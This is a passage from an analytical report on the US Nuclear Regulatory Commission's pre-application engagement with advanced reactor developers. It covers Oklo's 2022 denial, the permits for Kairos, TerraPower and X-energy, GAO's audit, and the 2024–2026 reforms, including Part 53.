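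The white paper had no official standing either. Each version carried a notice that NRC managers and lawyers had not reviewed it and that readers should not treat its contents as agency positions. Even so, two NRC branch chiefs recommended the program to prospective applicants in a letter of July 14, 2021, *Draft White Paper on Pre-application Engagement*, and said it would become part of formal guidance. Sebrosky (2021) had circulated a draft of that guidance six days earlier in *Draft White Paper Associated with Advanced Reactor Content of Application Project*, with the pre-application material as an appendix.

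Formal guidance took almost three more years. The NRC asked for public comments on a draft in May 2023 (*Draft Interim Staff Guidance*, 2023) and announced the final version in April 2024 (*Interim Staff Guidance*, 2024). Appendix A of the NRC's *Review of Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Advanced Reactor Applications* (2024) now describes the program. That document was written for reactors that do not use water as coolant, but the guidance generally applies to every type, according to the NRC's *Pre-application activities* page.

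The program changed little between drafts, but the staff's promises became more cautious. In an earlier draft, the NRC's *Preapplication Engagement to Optimize Application Reviews*, the staff said they "will" complete the acceptance review of a well-prepared application in two weeks. By May 2021, they had changed "will" to "could". In May 2021 they proposed to review key elements of a design and document their evaluation, but in 2024 they proposed to consider those elements and document their views. The final version is guidance, which developers do not have to follow.

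### Six ways to get an answer

The developer pays for the staff's time in all of the interactions below. They differ most in how far the NRC commits itself.

| Instrument | What the developer provides | What the NRC returns | Does the answer bind? | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | A presentation and questions | The staff's spoken views | No | The meeting and a summary, except for closed sessions on trade secrets or security |
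| White paper | A proposed position or unfamiliar feature, with questions | Written or spoken observations | No | The feedback, and a copy of the paper without its trade secrets |
| Topical report | Complete evidence on one safety question | A safety evaluation | It binds the staff in practice, within stated conditions | The evaluation and the report, both without trade secrets |
| Audit | Access to calculations, computer models and internal records | Discussion and a summary of what the staff examined | No | The summary, but few of the records |
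| Regulatory gap analysis | A list of rules the design will not meet in the usual way | Feedback on exemptions or other solutions | No | A copy without trade secrets |
| Readiness assessment | A draft application and access to the people who wrote it | Written observations on gaps | No, and the NRC can still refuse to docket the application | The observations, but often not the draft |

White papers are the quickest way for a developer to get written feedback from the NRC staff. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports* page, a typical review takes three to four months and 100 to 150 staff hours. The developer can ask for a shorter or longer review and say which questions matter most. It often receives draft comments and discusses them with the staff in a public meeting before getting the final version. The comments contain no regulatory findings, so the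 developer cannot cite them later as approval.

The NRC also tells developers not to submit several options and ask which one it prefers, because a regulator should not act as a consultant. If it recommended a cooling system, for example, it would find it awkward to reject that system later. This can frustrate a young company that wants to know which of two cooling systems would be easier to license, because it has to choose one and ask for comments on that.

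TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, relied on white papers to meet the tight schedule of a federal demonstration program. Tara Neider, who led the project, told the 2022 session that the staff had responded to two of them, agreeing with both and giving useful advice about where to add detail. She also described two risks that a white paper does not protect against: the one or two reviewers at a meeting might be satisfied while three others "back in the office" had separate objections, and the people TerraPower was dealing with might leave before it applied.

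A gap analysis covers rules that do not fit the design. The NRC's examples are the size of the emergency planning zone and the number of armed guards. For each such rule, a developer can ask for an exemption, or the commissioners can issue an order or a rule specific to that design. Some of these are policy questions that only the commissioners can decide, so the staff want to hear about them as early as possible. NuScale's dispute about control rods showed that raising a question early does not guarantee an early answer.

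In an audit, engineers from both sides can examine the same calculation. Dudek gave the example of a developer and the NRC each using its own computer programs to analyze the same problem, then checking whether the answers agree within a sensible range. For the PRA, the staff look at the criticisms outside experts made in a peer review and how the developer dealt with them. The records generally stay with the company, but if the staff later need one to support a licensing decision, the company has to submit it formally.

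The readiness assessment is the last step, and the staff prefer to hold it at least six months before the application. They compare the draft with what a complete application should contain and look for major new problems. *NRC framework for Licensing at INL* (2025), a slide deck by the National Reactor Innovation Center, a Department of Energy program, also recommends the assessment. NuScale's second application shows that the step can be useful, because the staff found significant gaps in a draft, although the company still filed about six weeks later.

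### How a topical report becomes an approval

Only a topical report gives a developer something close to a decision. Kairos Power is developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. Its head of regulatory affairs, Peter Hastings, told the 2022 session that the company had submitted 11 topical reports in its first five years and that the NRC staff had approved most of them, at least in draft. The NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports* page and the panelists' accounts describe how the agency handles a report.

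1. The developer mentions the report in its engagement plan and meets the staff three to six months before submitting it.
2. It submits one version with its trade secrets and another without them. The report has to deal with a specific safety question that reviewers can judge separately from any one application, and contain complete information on it.
3. The staff check whether they can accept the report for review. If they can, they set a schedule and estimate the hours.
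4. Reviewers question the developer. On an ordinary report, this means an exchange of formal letters. Kairos and the staff tried a shorter method on some of its early reports: the staff sent their questions informally, the two sides talked if a question was unclear, and Kairos usually answered by revising the report. The questions, answers and revisions still went into the official record.
5. The staff write a safety evaluation. The ACRS can review it too, which lets its members raise objections long before the application.
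6. The staff issue the final evaluation, and the developer adds an "A" to the report's number to show that the NRC has approved it.

Reviews do not always finish on schedule. The review of one Kairos report was supposed to take a year and took more than three, which Hastings blamed on an NRC office that had moved its people to other work. Four of the 11 reports were still under review in March 2022, when the staff were already reviewing the company's application to build a test reactor. A company can cite an unapproved report in its application, but the NRC must approve the report before it issues the permit or license. The drawback is that the staff then have to review the reports and the application at the same time, as NuScale's reviewers did.

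An approval comes with "limitations and conditions" on where the developer may use the approved method. Suppose a company has tested a formula for how quickly hot fuel loses heat to molten salt, at salt temperatures between 550 and 700 degrees Celsius. The NRC staff might approve the formula for that range, on the condition that the company also tests the final shape of its fuel. If the later application stays within the range and includes the test results, the staff will check only that the company met the conditions and will not review the formula again. If the salt in the design reaches 750 degrees, the company has to justify the formula at the higher temperature. NuScale's heat-limit supplement for its larger module is a real example.

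The conditions can also cover evidence that does not exist yet. Hastings said that when a Kairos method needed more test data, the staff often approved the method and made the data a condition of using it. Kairos could then continue its design knowing how the staff would judge the results, but it still bore the risk that the tests would go badly.

Several speakers at the 2022 session said topical reports have "finality", but this is weaker than the finality of a certified design. A topical report is an agreement with the staff, so the commissioners can still take a different view, and members of the public who obtain a hearing on a later license application can still challenge the report's method.

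### Why methods come first

The NRC staff named seven subjects on which they wanted a topical report or a plan to approve before the application:

- **Principal design criteria.** These are the basic requirements for the plant, such as being able to shut down and remove heat after any expected failure. The NRC's general criteria assume a water-cooled reactor, so developers of other types have to propose their own.
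- **The choice of accidents.** The developer explains how it will select the events its plant must survive, and how it will decide which equipment is important to safety.
- **Fuel qualification.** The developer has to show that fuel made to a given specification will behave as the safety analysis assumes.
- **The source term.** This is the amount and kind of radioactive material that could escape in an accident.
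- **Accident analysis methods.** These include the computer programs that predict temperatures, pressures and flows, and the tests that show whether the predictions are right.
- **Quality assurance.** The staff want to approve the program before the company does much work under it.
- **Protection of security information.** The NRC will not share sensitive details about the attacks a plant must withstand until the developer has shown that it can protect them.

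The staff suggested meetings, audits or white papers for the PRA, new design features, policy questions and unfamiliar engineering standards. They also wanted discussion of environmental questions to start about two years before a developer applied. If a site might contain an endangered species, for example, biologists may be able to count it only at certain times of year, so a developer who starts late may have to wait for the next season.

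Most of these subjects concern how the developer will show that its plant is safe, rather than the finished plant itself. This is mainly because a company preparing a construction permit application has usually not completed its design. The staff cannot reach firm conclusions about systems that nobody has designed, but they can judge whether a computer program predicts the results of an experiment, or whether a proposed fuel test covers the right temperatures.

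Methods also tend to outlast designs. A company that moves a pipe or adds a valve can often analyze the new layout with the same program. NuScale benefited from this reuse with its larger module.

Fuel testing is also slow, because samples can spend years in a research reactor. The NRC therefore divided fuel qualification into three stages, in which the staff approve the test plan, may watch the tests, and then check the results. If the developer plans to test its fuel only to 1,200 degrees and an accident could heat it to 1,400, reviewers can point this out before the samples go in. This is the most clearly staged part of the program, and probably the most useful, because the developer could not easily make up years spent on inadequate tests. The 2024 guidance added a similar process for structural materials.

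Approval of a method does not guarantee approval of the reactor. A developer can use the method correctly and find that the fuel gets too hot. The method can also produce accurate results for the wrong accidents, as happened when NuScale overlooked boron. Of the subjects on the staff's list, the choice of accidents therefore needs the closest scrutiny, because if reviewers accept an incomplete set, the omission may carry through the rest of the review.

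### The offer of a shorter review

The 2019 Act required the NRC to publish standard schedules for its reviews. In the white paper, the staff offered to set a schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one for any developer that completed all the pre-application items relevant to its application. A developer that completed only some of the items might get a smaller reduction. Six months is about 14% of the 42 months the staff planned for NuScale's first review.

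The offer had three conditions:

- The developer must answer the staff's questions by the agreed dates.
- It must not make substantive changes to the application after filing it.
- The design must not change significantly between the pre-application reviews and the application.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because early contact is partly meant to find problems while the design can still change. A developer that acts on the staff's advice may have to alter features the staff have already reviewed. The developer can satisfy both aims only by getting informal feedback while the design is still changing and submitting topical reports on subjects that have settled. NuScale, with its late valve, would have struggled to meet the condition.

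The staff took on less risk than the developer. A developer that changed its design could lose the shorter schedule, but it had no remedy if the staff finished reviewing a topical report late.

Kairos's application had a 21-month schedule, and Hastings guessed that it might have been 24 months without the early work. The company had spent about $1 million a year on early contact for four years. On those figures, each month saved cost more than $1 million. Hastings also said that an hour of review before the application saved less than an hour afterwards.

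He still thought the work was worthwhile because it reduced the risk of a bad surprise and reassured investors and customers. His estimate of 24 months was only a guess, and a regulatory affairs executive has some reason to defend his company's strategy. But his reasoning is sound for a new type of reactor. Saving three months matters much less than finding out, before the company has spent most of its money, whether the staff will accept its fuel tests.

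### Who pays

Under the 2019 Act, the NRC has to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It therefore charges developers by the hour for early advice as well as for formal reviews, with only occasional exemptions. At about $300 an hour, the NRC's rate in the early 2020s, the review of a typical white paper would cost a developer between $30,000 and $45,000.

Costs are hard to predict. Michelle Catts of GE Hitachi, a former NRC employee, said at the 2022 session that a company could not tell what a meeting would cost because it did not know how many NRC staff would attend. The estimates for topical reports left out the initial acceptance check, which could add significantly to the bill, and some reviews went well over the estimate. She thought the benefits still outweighed the costs. For a small company, though, hourly fees are a reason not to ask about something that might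 prove unimportant.

In 2024 Congress reduced this problem by requiring the NRC to leave most of its overhead out of the hourly rate it charges advanced reactor developers. The change took effect in October 2025 and cut the rate by roughly half. The discount also covers companies that have not applied yet, but only if they have submitted a licensing project plan, which began as a voluntary courtesy.

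### What the public can see

NRC rules generally make a developer's documents public unless the developer asks the agency to withhold information and justifies the request. The developer must mark the exact words or numbers it considers trade secrets and submit a sworn statement explaining why. The NRC warns that it may refuse a request if a developer marks a whole page to protect a few figures. NEI advised developers to assume that even their emails to NRC staff and notes of their telephone calls could become public.

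Meetings about schedules and staffing can be private, but NRC staff must keep safety questions out of them. Most technical meetings have an open part and, if necessary, a closed one. Neider described a meeting where an audience member asked, during the open part, about something TerraPower planned to explain in the closed part. The NRC customarily answers the public's questions, and its staff gave a wrong answer because the company had not yet explained the matter to them.

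TerraPower published almost everything, which drew criticism from opponents of nuclear power, but Neider thought the public had a right to the information. Hastings said public meetings had not inhibited Kairos's discussions with the staff. Both executives were speaking beside the NRC's chairman and were unlikely to criticize this openness, but companies with secrets to protect did keep using the system.

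The public can read and comment but has little power at this stage. The NRC does not hold a hearing on a topical report, so opponents have to wait for an application. The public copy may also omit the test results or temperature limits that an outside engineer would need to check the staff's judgment. In practice, the ACRS is the main independent check because its members can see the full version.

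### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada also review designs before a company applies to build them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators run Britain's Generic Design Assessment, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission runs the Vendor Design Review. Both are voluntary, and the developer pays for them.

| | Stages | Outputs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-application program | None fixed. The developer proposes topics and dates. | Comments on white papers and a safety evaluation of each approved topical report | Approved topical reports bind the staff in practice. Other feedback binds nobody. |
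| British Generic Design Assessment | Three steps: agreeing on the scope, assessing the fundamentals, and assessing the design in detail | A public statement after the second step. After the third, a design acceptance confirmation from the nuclear regulator and a similar statement from the environmental regulators. | It does not permit construction. The future operator still needs a site license and environmental permits. |
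| Canadian Vendor Design Review | Phase 1 checks whether the designer understands the rules and intends to meet them. Phase 2 looks for fundamental barriers to a license. An optional Phase 3 follows up on chosen subjects. | A confidential report to the designer and a public summary | None. The commission remains free to reach a different conclusion on a license. |

The British assessment goes furthest. Its third step is similar in depth to an American certification review, although it does not result in a regulation. The whole assessment can also take as long as an American review. The assessment of China's HPR1000 reactor lasted from January 2017 to February 2022. A developer can stop after the second step and still receive a public judgment on whether the regulators have found a fundamental problem.

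The Canadian review is lighter and closer to what the NRC did for PRISM. It covers 19 subjects, from the fuel to the control system, so it is less likely than the American program to miss an important area. But it gives the designer no approval to cite later. An American developer can get a firm answer about its fuel or computer models while the rest of the plant is only roughly designed, but the NRC may not comment on parts the developer did not ask about.

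GE Hitachi used the Canadian and American systems together for its BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor. Catts said the company used to license a reactor in one country and then redo much of the work to redesign it for the next. This time it wanted to learn several regulators' requirements early and put them all into one standard design.

Early review is voluntary in all three countries. Developers take part because their reactors will eventually need a license, and the people giving the early advice work for the agency that will decide whether to grant it.

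## What early engagement achieved for advanced reactors, 2020 to 2026

The NRC offered shorter reviews in return for early contact, but outcomes varied among four companies with unfamiliar reactors. The NRC denied Oklo's application in January 2022, after almost four years of contact. It later approved construction of reactors designed by Kairos Power, TerraPower and X-energy.

The review times below run from the day the NRC docketed the application to the day the staff finished their safety evaluation or, in Oklo's case, denied the application.

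| | Oklo | Kairos Power | TerraPower | X-energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Aurora, Idaho | Hermes test reactor, Tennessee | Natrium, Wyoming | Long Mott, Texas |
| Contact before applying | Almost 4 years | About 4 years | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Topical reports approved | None on its accident analysis | Seven of 11 by March 2022, some only in draft | Several | Several |
| Applied for | Combined license | Construction permit | Construction permit | Construction permit |
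| Application date | March 2020 | September 2021 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Planned review | 36 months | 21 months | 27 months | 18 months |
| Actual review | 19 months | About 18 months | About 18 months | About 18 months |
| Outcome | Denied, January 2022 | Permit, December 2023 | Permit, March 2026 | Permit, late 2026 |

The three successful reviews took almost the same time, although X-energy had talked to the NRC beforehand for more than twice as long as TerraPower. Oklo's review was unsuccessful, although the company had about as much early contact with the NRC as Kairos. The length of early engagement therefore explains very little about the results, and how each company used that time matters more.

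### What Oklo's early contact lacked

Oklo wanted to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC opened its first pre-application file on the company in April 2016. Over the next four years, the two sides discussed subjects including the core, risk analysis, design criteria, security and emergency planning. NRC staff also approved Oklo's quality assurance program.

Oklo then applied for a combined license, which requires a complete design. *Oklo Inc* (2022), the NRC's letter denying the application, reports that the staff found large gaps. Normally they would have listed the gaps and given the company about six months to fill them or withdraw. Instead they docketed the application in June 2020 and devised a two-step review. They expected to settle four basic questions in five months and then set a schedule for everything else.

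Oklo and the NRC staff never settled two of the four issues. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident Oklo considered plausible. If a reactor can survive that accident, the designer can argue that it will survive all milder ones, but the argument fails if the designer has picked the wrong accident. The other was safety classification, which decides what equipment has to meet the strictest standards. Oklo had concluded that Aurora needed no such equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. That might be true of a very small reactor, but the staff could not follow how Oklo had reached its conclusion.

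The staff held public meetings, examined Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. Oklo's answers in October 2020 did not resolve the two issues, and in December the company asked for a pause. In July 2021 it submitted a topical report on each issue. The staff found that the reports described concepts instead of methods that another engineer could repeat, and they listed eight areas that needed more information. Oklo revised both reports in October, but the staff saw nothing substantially new in them. On January 6, 2022, they declined to review the reports and denied the application. They made no finding on whether Aurora was safe and left Oklo free to apply again.

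According to the letter, the early contact had helped so little because Oklo had not used the staff's feedback in its application and had changed the design or its technical basis after the discussions. In one case, Oklo tried out an early version of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyze and classifying equipment. The NRC later endorsed that method, but Oklo based its application on its own method instead. Oklo was entitled to do this, but it discarded the early work most relevant to the two questions on which its application failed.

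Oklo also submitted its topical reports late, 16 months after its application, when the staff could not plan the rest of the review without them. If Oklo had submitted them in 2018, it would probably have received the same criticism without a stalled license application and a public denial. It is less clear whether it would then have produced the missing analysis, since the staff asked for it repeatedly in 2020 and 2021 without success.

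The letter is the NRC's own account, and the agency had reason to show that its staff had been patient. The NRC was also responsible for some of the wasted time, because it docketed an incomplete application in June 2020. Refusing to do so would have made it clear to Oklo that the application was not ready. Power Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022) reports that Oklo said it was eager to continue working with the NRC.

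Oklo later took several of the steps it had skipped. It sent the NRC a licensing project plan in September 2022 and later submitted a topical report on its design criteria. In 2025 the NRC staff did a readiness assessment of the first part of a new application, for a much larger reactor. The NRC's *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors*, a list of companies in early contact with the agency, still included Oklo in September 2025.

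### The three companies that got permits

Kairos asked the NRC for less than Oklo did and supported its request with more evidence. Its Hermes test reactor will produce up to 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Federal law requires the NRC to regulate test reactors as lightly as safety allows, and the construction permit Kairos sought requires only a preliminary design.

Kairos and Oklo both built their safety cases around one severe accident instead of a long list of accidents, so that approach does not explain why Oklo's Aurora application failed. The difference was that Kairos had written topical reports on how its fuel would behave and how much radioactive material could escape. Some were still under review when Kairos applied, but the staff could check the company's reasoning one step at a time. They finished their safety evaluation in June 2023, about three months early. According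 to a staff paper, Kairos's permit was the first that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water since the agency was created in 1975.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build its sodium-cooled reactor near a coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC first planned to finish the review in August 2026. In 2025 it moved the date up to the end of that year, and the staff finished at the beginning of December. Something other than TerraPower's early work must have prompted the agency to cut eight months from the original 27-month schedule, because the company had done that work before the schedule was set. The early work may still have made the faster review possible.

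X-energy had the longest preparation. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied in March 2025 to build four of X-energy's helium-cooled reactors, which would supply steam and 320 megawatts of electricity to a Dow plant on the Texas coast. World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026) traces X-energy's contact with the NRC back to 2018 and mentions decades of government research on this type of reactor, which gave X-energy evidence it did not have to produce itself. The NRC staff completed their environmental review in May 2026 and their safety evaluation on October 30. The NRC (2026) announced the permit, calling it the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. It was also the third for an advanced reactor that year.

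### Why most of them chose construction permits

A certification would not have let any of these companies start building. It suits a company that has finished designing a reactor and expects to sell many identical copies. TerraPower and X-energy each had one site for a first plant, and Kairos wanted a test reactor to learn from.

The design of a first plant is also likely to change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, makes this point about new reactor types in *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023). Equipment tests may show that the design does not perform as expected, and the NRC then has to repeat part of its review. Under the two-step route, the developer can do some of this testing during construction and include the results in its application for an operating license.

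The terms of federal funding added to the pressure. The Department of Energy had agreed to contribute up to $1.98 billion to TerraPower's plant and $1.23 billion to X-energy's, but each company had to license, build and operate a reactor within seven years unless it obtained an extension. NuScale's certification had taken six years from application to final rule and did not authorize construction, so a certification would have used up most of that time.

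The two-step route still has the drawback that the staff will judge the final designs only after the owners have spent much of the construction budget. Approved topical reports should reduce that risk for the methods they cover. Oklo, by contrast, had chosen a combined license for a design whose basic safety argument the staff did not yet understand.

### What the auditors found

GAO's report is the most useful outside assessment of the NRC's early contact with developers, but GAO did not measure whether that contact shortened reviews. Its auditors read NRC documents and interviewed agency officials and 17 outsiders: six developers, three former NRC employees, three academics or research organizations, and five interested groups. GAO warns that their opinions do not represent everyone in the field.

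Some of the outsiders (GAO uses "some" to mean two to six) said early contact made communication with the NRC more efficient. One said it let a developer and the NRC staff agree in advance on how to handle exemptions from rules that did not fit the reactor. Some also praised the NRC's core teams, but others doubted the NRC would have enough people for them once several applications arrived together.

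GAO was more critical of how the NRC had explained the program. The guidance was still a draft in 2023, and one person said NRC staff expected developers to comply with drafts as if they were final. The NRC called early contact voluntary, but it offered shorter reviews to companies that took part, and it had criticized Oklo for doing too little. GAO concluded that participation was "an unwritten rule".

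That is a fair description of the pressure on developers, but GAO goes too far in saying that the NRC based its denial partly on Oklo's limited contact. In its letter, the NRC gives missing information as the legal ground for the denial. It discusses the early contact separately, mainly to explain why that contact had not resolved the problem. A company that skipped early contact but submitted a complete application would not have given the NRC the same ground for denial.

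GAO made four recommendations, and the NRC generally agreed with the report:

- The NRC should write procedures for scheduling the review of an incomplete application. It had none when it accepted Oklo's, and Oklo complained that it did not know how or when the review would proceed.
- It should finish its guidance and make clear how much early contact it expects. The NRC did so the following year.
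- It should measure whether its efforts to recruit and keep staff are working.
- It should tell developers how and when to involve the ACRS. Many of the people GAO interviewed found the committee's role unclear, and one said that it could take months to get a meeting.

The recommendation on staffing may matter most. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, the number of NRC staff assigned to licensing new reactors fell by an average of 16% a year. The division responsible for advanced reactors was 57 people short in fiscal year 2023. In May 2023, the NRC was in early contact with 16 developers while reviewing three applications. If the same specialists do both jobs, the time they spend on companies that never apply leaves them less time to review applications.

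The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency from within, has said much less about early engagement. None of the 11 audits and evaluations listed in two consecutive reports to Congress examined early contact with developers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists nine, on subjects ranging from emergency diesel generators to telework. The next edition (2026) lists two more, on the agency's accounts and its main management challenges.

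The NRC Office of the Inspector General's annual report, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), says that novel designs often lead to long reviews, but does not consider whether early contact helps. The 2024 edition says that reviewers of small reactors must consider how the parts of a design affect one another and the safety of the whole plant. This is hard to do through separate topical reports.

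The NRC's own accounts of the NuScale and Oklo reviews give qualified support for early engagement, but each explains only one case, and neither estimates how much time early engagement saves.

### Did early contact shorten the reviews?

The staff spent 41 months reviewing NuScale's first design and 18 months on each of these three permits. Comparing these times is misleading because NuScale submitted a nearly complete design for a decision that would bind the agency for years, while the other companies submitted preliminary designs that the staff will examine again. For NuScale's second design, the staff again had to judge a final design, but they reused much of the first review and took only four months longer than they did on each permit.

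Kairos is another example of reuse. In July 2023 it applied to build Hermes 2, a pair of similar reactors that would generate electricity, and it received permits 16 months later. The first Hermes had taken about 27 months from application to permit. Early contact explains only part of the difference, because the staff had already formally reviewed nearly the same technology.

The successful companies also differed from Oklo in ways that would have helped them even without early engagement. TerraPower and X-energy had very large federal awards and could afford more engineers and more tests. Nearly all the developers GAO interviewed had hired former NRC employees. A well-funded company with experienced staff is likely to write both good topical reports and a good application, so the quality of the application need not result from the reports.

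The NRC changed during these years too. When Oklo applied, the agency's staff had little recent practice in reviewing reactors that are not cooled by water, but by 2025 they had completed several such reviews. In May 2025 the agency also shortened its schedules to match an executive order. The staff wrote a full environmental impact statement for Kairos's Hermes reactor but only a shorter environmental assessment for Long Mott. The wait between the completed safety evaluation and the permit also fell, from six months for Hermes to about three for TerraPower and no more than about five weeks for Long Mott. Early engagement can hardly explain this shorter wait, because the technical review was already over.

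Early engagement may have moved some of the review work earlier rather than reducing it. X-energy's formal review took about 18 months, but more than eight years passed between its first contact with the NRC and the permit. Not all of that time was regulatory delay, since the company spent much of it designing and testing its reactor. But the 18-month figure leaves out the parts of the safety case that NRC staff had already reviewed. Hastings's guess that Kairos saved three months is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the time saved.

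The NRC could use its own billing records to estimate the effect of early engagement better than four cases allow. Within each application, it could compare the staff hours and formal questions for subjects that an approved topical report covered with those for subjects that none did, which would remove the differences between companies. It would have to include the hours spent on the topical reports themselves, and allow for companies' tendency to choose the hardest subjects for them.

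Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the modest claim that early contact probably helps when a company submits a complete method, gets a written judgment on it and then uses that method in its application. Kairos mostly followed these steps, and Oklo did not. The companies' records do not support a specific estimate of the months saved, or give any reason to think that more years of contact lead to a faster review.

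### Did early contact make any design safer?

A shorter review helps a developer, but the public has more interest in whether early contact leads to a safer reactor. GAO's interviews provide little evidence on this, because the benefits GAO reports concern communication, exemptions and continuity of staff, and none of them is an improvement to a reactor.

The clearest example is PRISM, whose designers changed it after the NRC staff questioned its passive shutdown, but that happened long before the current program. GE Hitachi, which inherited PRISM, later became TerraPower's partner on Natrium, so some of what the designers learned may have carried over to that reactor, which is now under construction.

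NuScale is a less encouraging case. Reviewers and tests improved its design before anyone built it, for example by prompting NuScale to add holes to the riser, but those changes came during the formal review. The early talks had not revealed the problems.

Oklo changed its design after its early meetings, but the NRC letter does not give the reasons. The company may have been responding to a safety concern, cutting costs or trying to get more power from the reactor. A design change that follows a meeting with a regulator is evidence of a safety improvement only if someone records the problem and how the new design fixes it.

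Public records of early engagement are probably incomplete. If an NRC reviewer questions a valve in a closed meeting, the designer may replace it before the drawing appears in any public document. Outsiders would then see only the better version and have no reason to credit the NRC. Early engagement could therefore have improved these reactors more than the published documents show, but the gaps in the record also make it easy to claim improvements that never happened.

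Early engagement could also make a reactor safer without changing its design. If the staff persuade a company to test its fuel at a higher temperature, the test may provide better evidence for the same fuel or show that the fuel fails. The operating license reviews for Hermes, Natrium and Long Mott will give outsiders a better chance to judge whether early engagement improved safety. The staff will then have both a preliminary and a final design for each plant, and could explain in their safety evaluations which changes the companies made for safety and who first noticed each problem.

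## Deadlines, new routes and the dispute over independence, 2024 to 2026

While the NRC was reviewing TerraPower's and X-energy's applications, Congress and the White House changed what they wanted from the agency. Congress told it in 2024 to avoid limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily, and in 2025 President Trump gave it fixed deadlines. The NRC then rewrote many of its rules, including several that set what a designer has to prove before construction. Supporters expect the new rules to remove delays that did not improve safety, but critics doubt the agency can still refuse a reactor the White House wants.

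### A wider mission and a fixed clock

The Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy (ADVANCE) Act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and became law in July 2024. Congress kept the "adequate protection" standard but ordered the NRC to add to its mission statement a commitment to efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commissioners adopted the new statement in January 2025. It does not decide any application, but it gives reviewers a reason to treat delay as harmful too.

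The Act also lowered the hourly fees for advanced reactor developers, including those still in early contact with the agency. It authorized prizes that would repay the NRC fees of the first companies to license certain kinds of advanced reactor. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that Congress asked for a faster process for new license applications and for strategies for very small reactors. The faster process applied to combined licenses for already licensed designs at existing nuclear sites and gave the NRC about 25 months to decide.

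Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on May 23, 2025. He ordered the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and to enforce the deadline by capping the fees it could collect. He also told it to revise its regulations wholesale, reconsider how it limits radiation doses, and reorganize its staff. He gave it nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them.

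The clock starts at the first required step in licensing and stops only if the applicant fails to do its part. Early engagement is voluntary, so time spent on it doesn't count toward the deadline. This gives the NRC and the applicant a stronger reason to settle difficult questions before an application, but it also makes the deadline a poor measure of how long the whole process takes.

The deadline is hard to meet even for a familiar design. The staff took 22 months to approve NuScale's larger module after docketing the application, and the 18-month reviews of TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy covered only preliminary designs.

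### Part 53: the designer proposes the criteria

Part 53 is the NRC's third set of licensing rules for power reactors, and it is optional. Congress asked for it in 2019. The rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on April 29, more than a year and a half before the legal deadline.

eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, the relevant part of the Part 53 rule, lets a company apply for the same kinds of permission as the older rules, including a construction permit, a combined license, a standard design approval or a certification. These approvals have hardly changed, and the main difference is in how the designer makes its safety case.

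| | Part 52 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria | The NRC's general criteria for water-cooled reactors, which other designs have to adapt | Criteria that the designer derives from an analysis of its own reactor |
| Role of risk assessment | The designer submits a PRA alongside the deterministic analysis | A PRA or another systematic risk evaluation helps decide which events and equipment matter |
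| Failure of a backup | The analysis usually assumes that one safety component fails | The designer can show in other ways that safety does not depend on a single protection |
| Radiation limit for design-basis accidents | 25 rem in two hours at the edge of the exclusion area | The same |
| Length of a certification | 40 years, renewable | The same |
| Length of a design approval | 15 years, not renewable | The same |
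| Grounds for changing a certification | Seven | The same seven |

The designer first identifies what could go wrong, including combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards such as floods. It then states what each safety feature must do in those events and shows that the feature can do it. For design-basis accidents, the plant must meet the fixed dose limit. For the other events, the designer proposes overall measures of risk, which need the NRC's approval.

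Equipment that the plant needs in a design-basis accident must meet the strictest standards. Part 53 also has a middle category for equipment that is not needed in those accidents but reduces risk significantly. Suppose a reactor can survive every design-basis accident without its backup pump, but the pump halves the chance of fuel damage in rarer accidents. The designer would have to set requirements that make the pump reliable enough for that role, but the pump would not have to meet the strictest standards.

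This approach would have helped the MHTGR's designers, who wanted to rely on coated fuel particles instead of a leak-tight containment building. Under Part 53, a designer can propose a "functional containment", a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material, without requesting an exemption. The MHTGR's designers would still have needed tests to show that the coatings work. Much like the older rules, Part 53 lets a designer prove this through analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination.

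Part 53 also allows a company to build first and standardize later. If the NRC has issued an operating license or a custom combined license for essentially the same plant, the company can cite that license when applying for a certification. The staff should rely on their earlier findings as far as practicable, as they would with a standard design approval. A developer could use a first plant to find design mistakes before finalizing the standard version, which was not possible for the AP1000.

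Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expected approvals under Part 53 to take at most 18 months and applications to cost at most half as much, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). In 2023 the agency had estimated that a single applicant would save $53.6 million to $68.2 million. These figures are all forecasts, because no company had yet completed the Part 53 process.

Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, another law firm's analysis, says that the NRC expects more rigorous analysis in return for the flexibility. That analysis will help only if it covers the right accidents, so early scrutiny of the designer's list of possible accidents matters even more under Part 53.

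### Using evidence from government demonstration reactors

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) can authorize some reactors without an NRC license. They use this power mainly for research, demonstrations and national security. In 2025 Trump encouraged them to use it more, so a company might run its first reactor with one department's authorization and then ask the NRC to license a commercial version.

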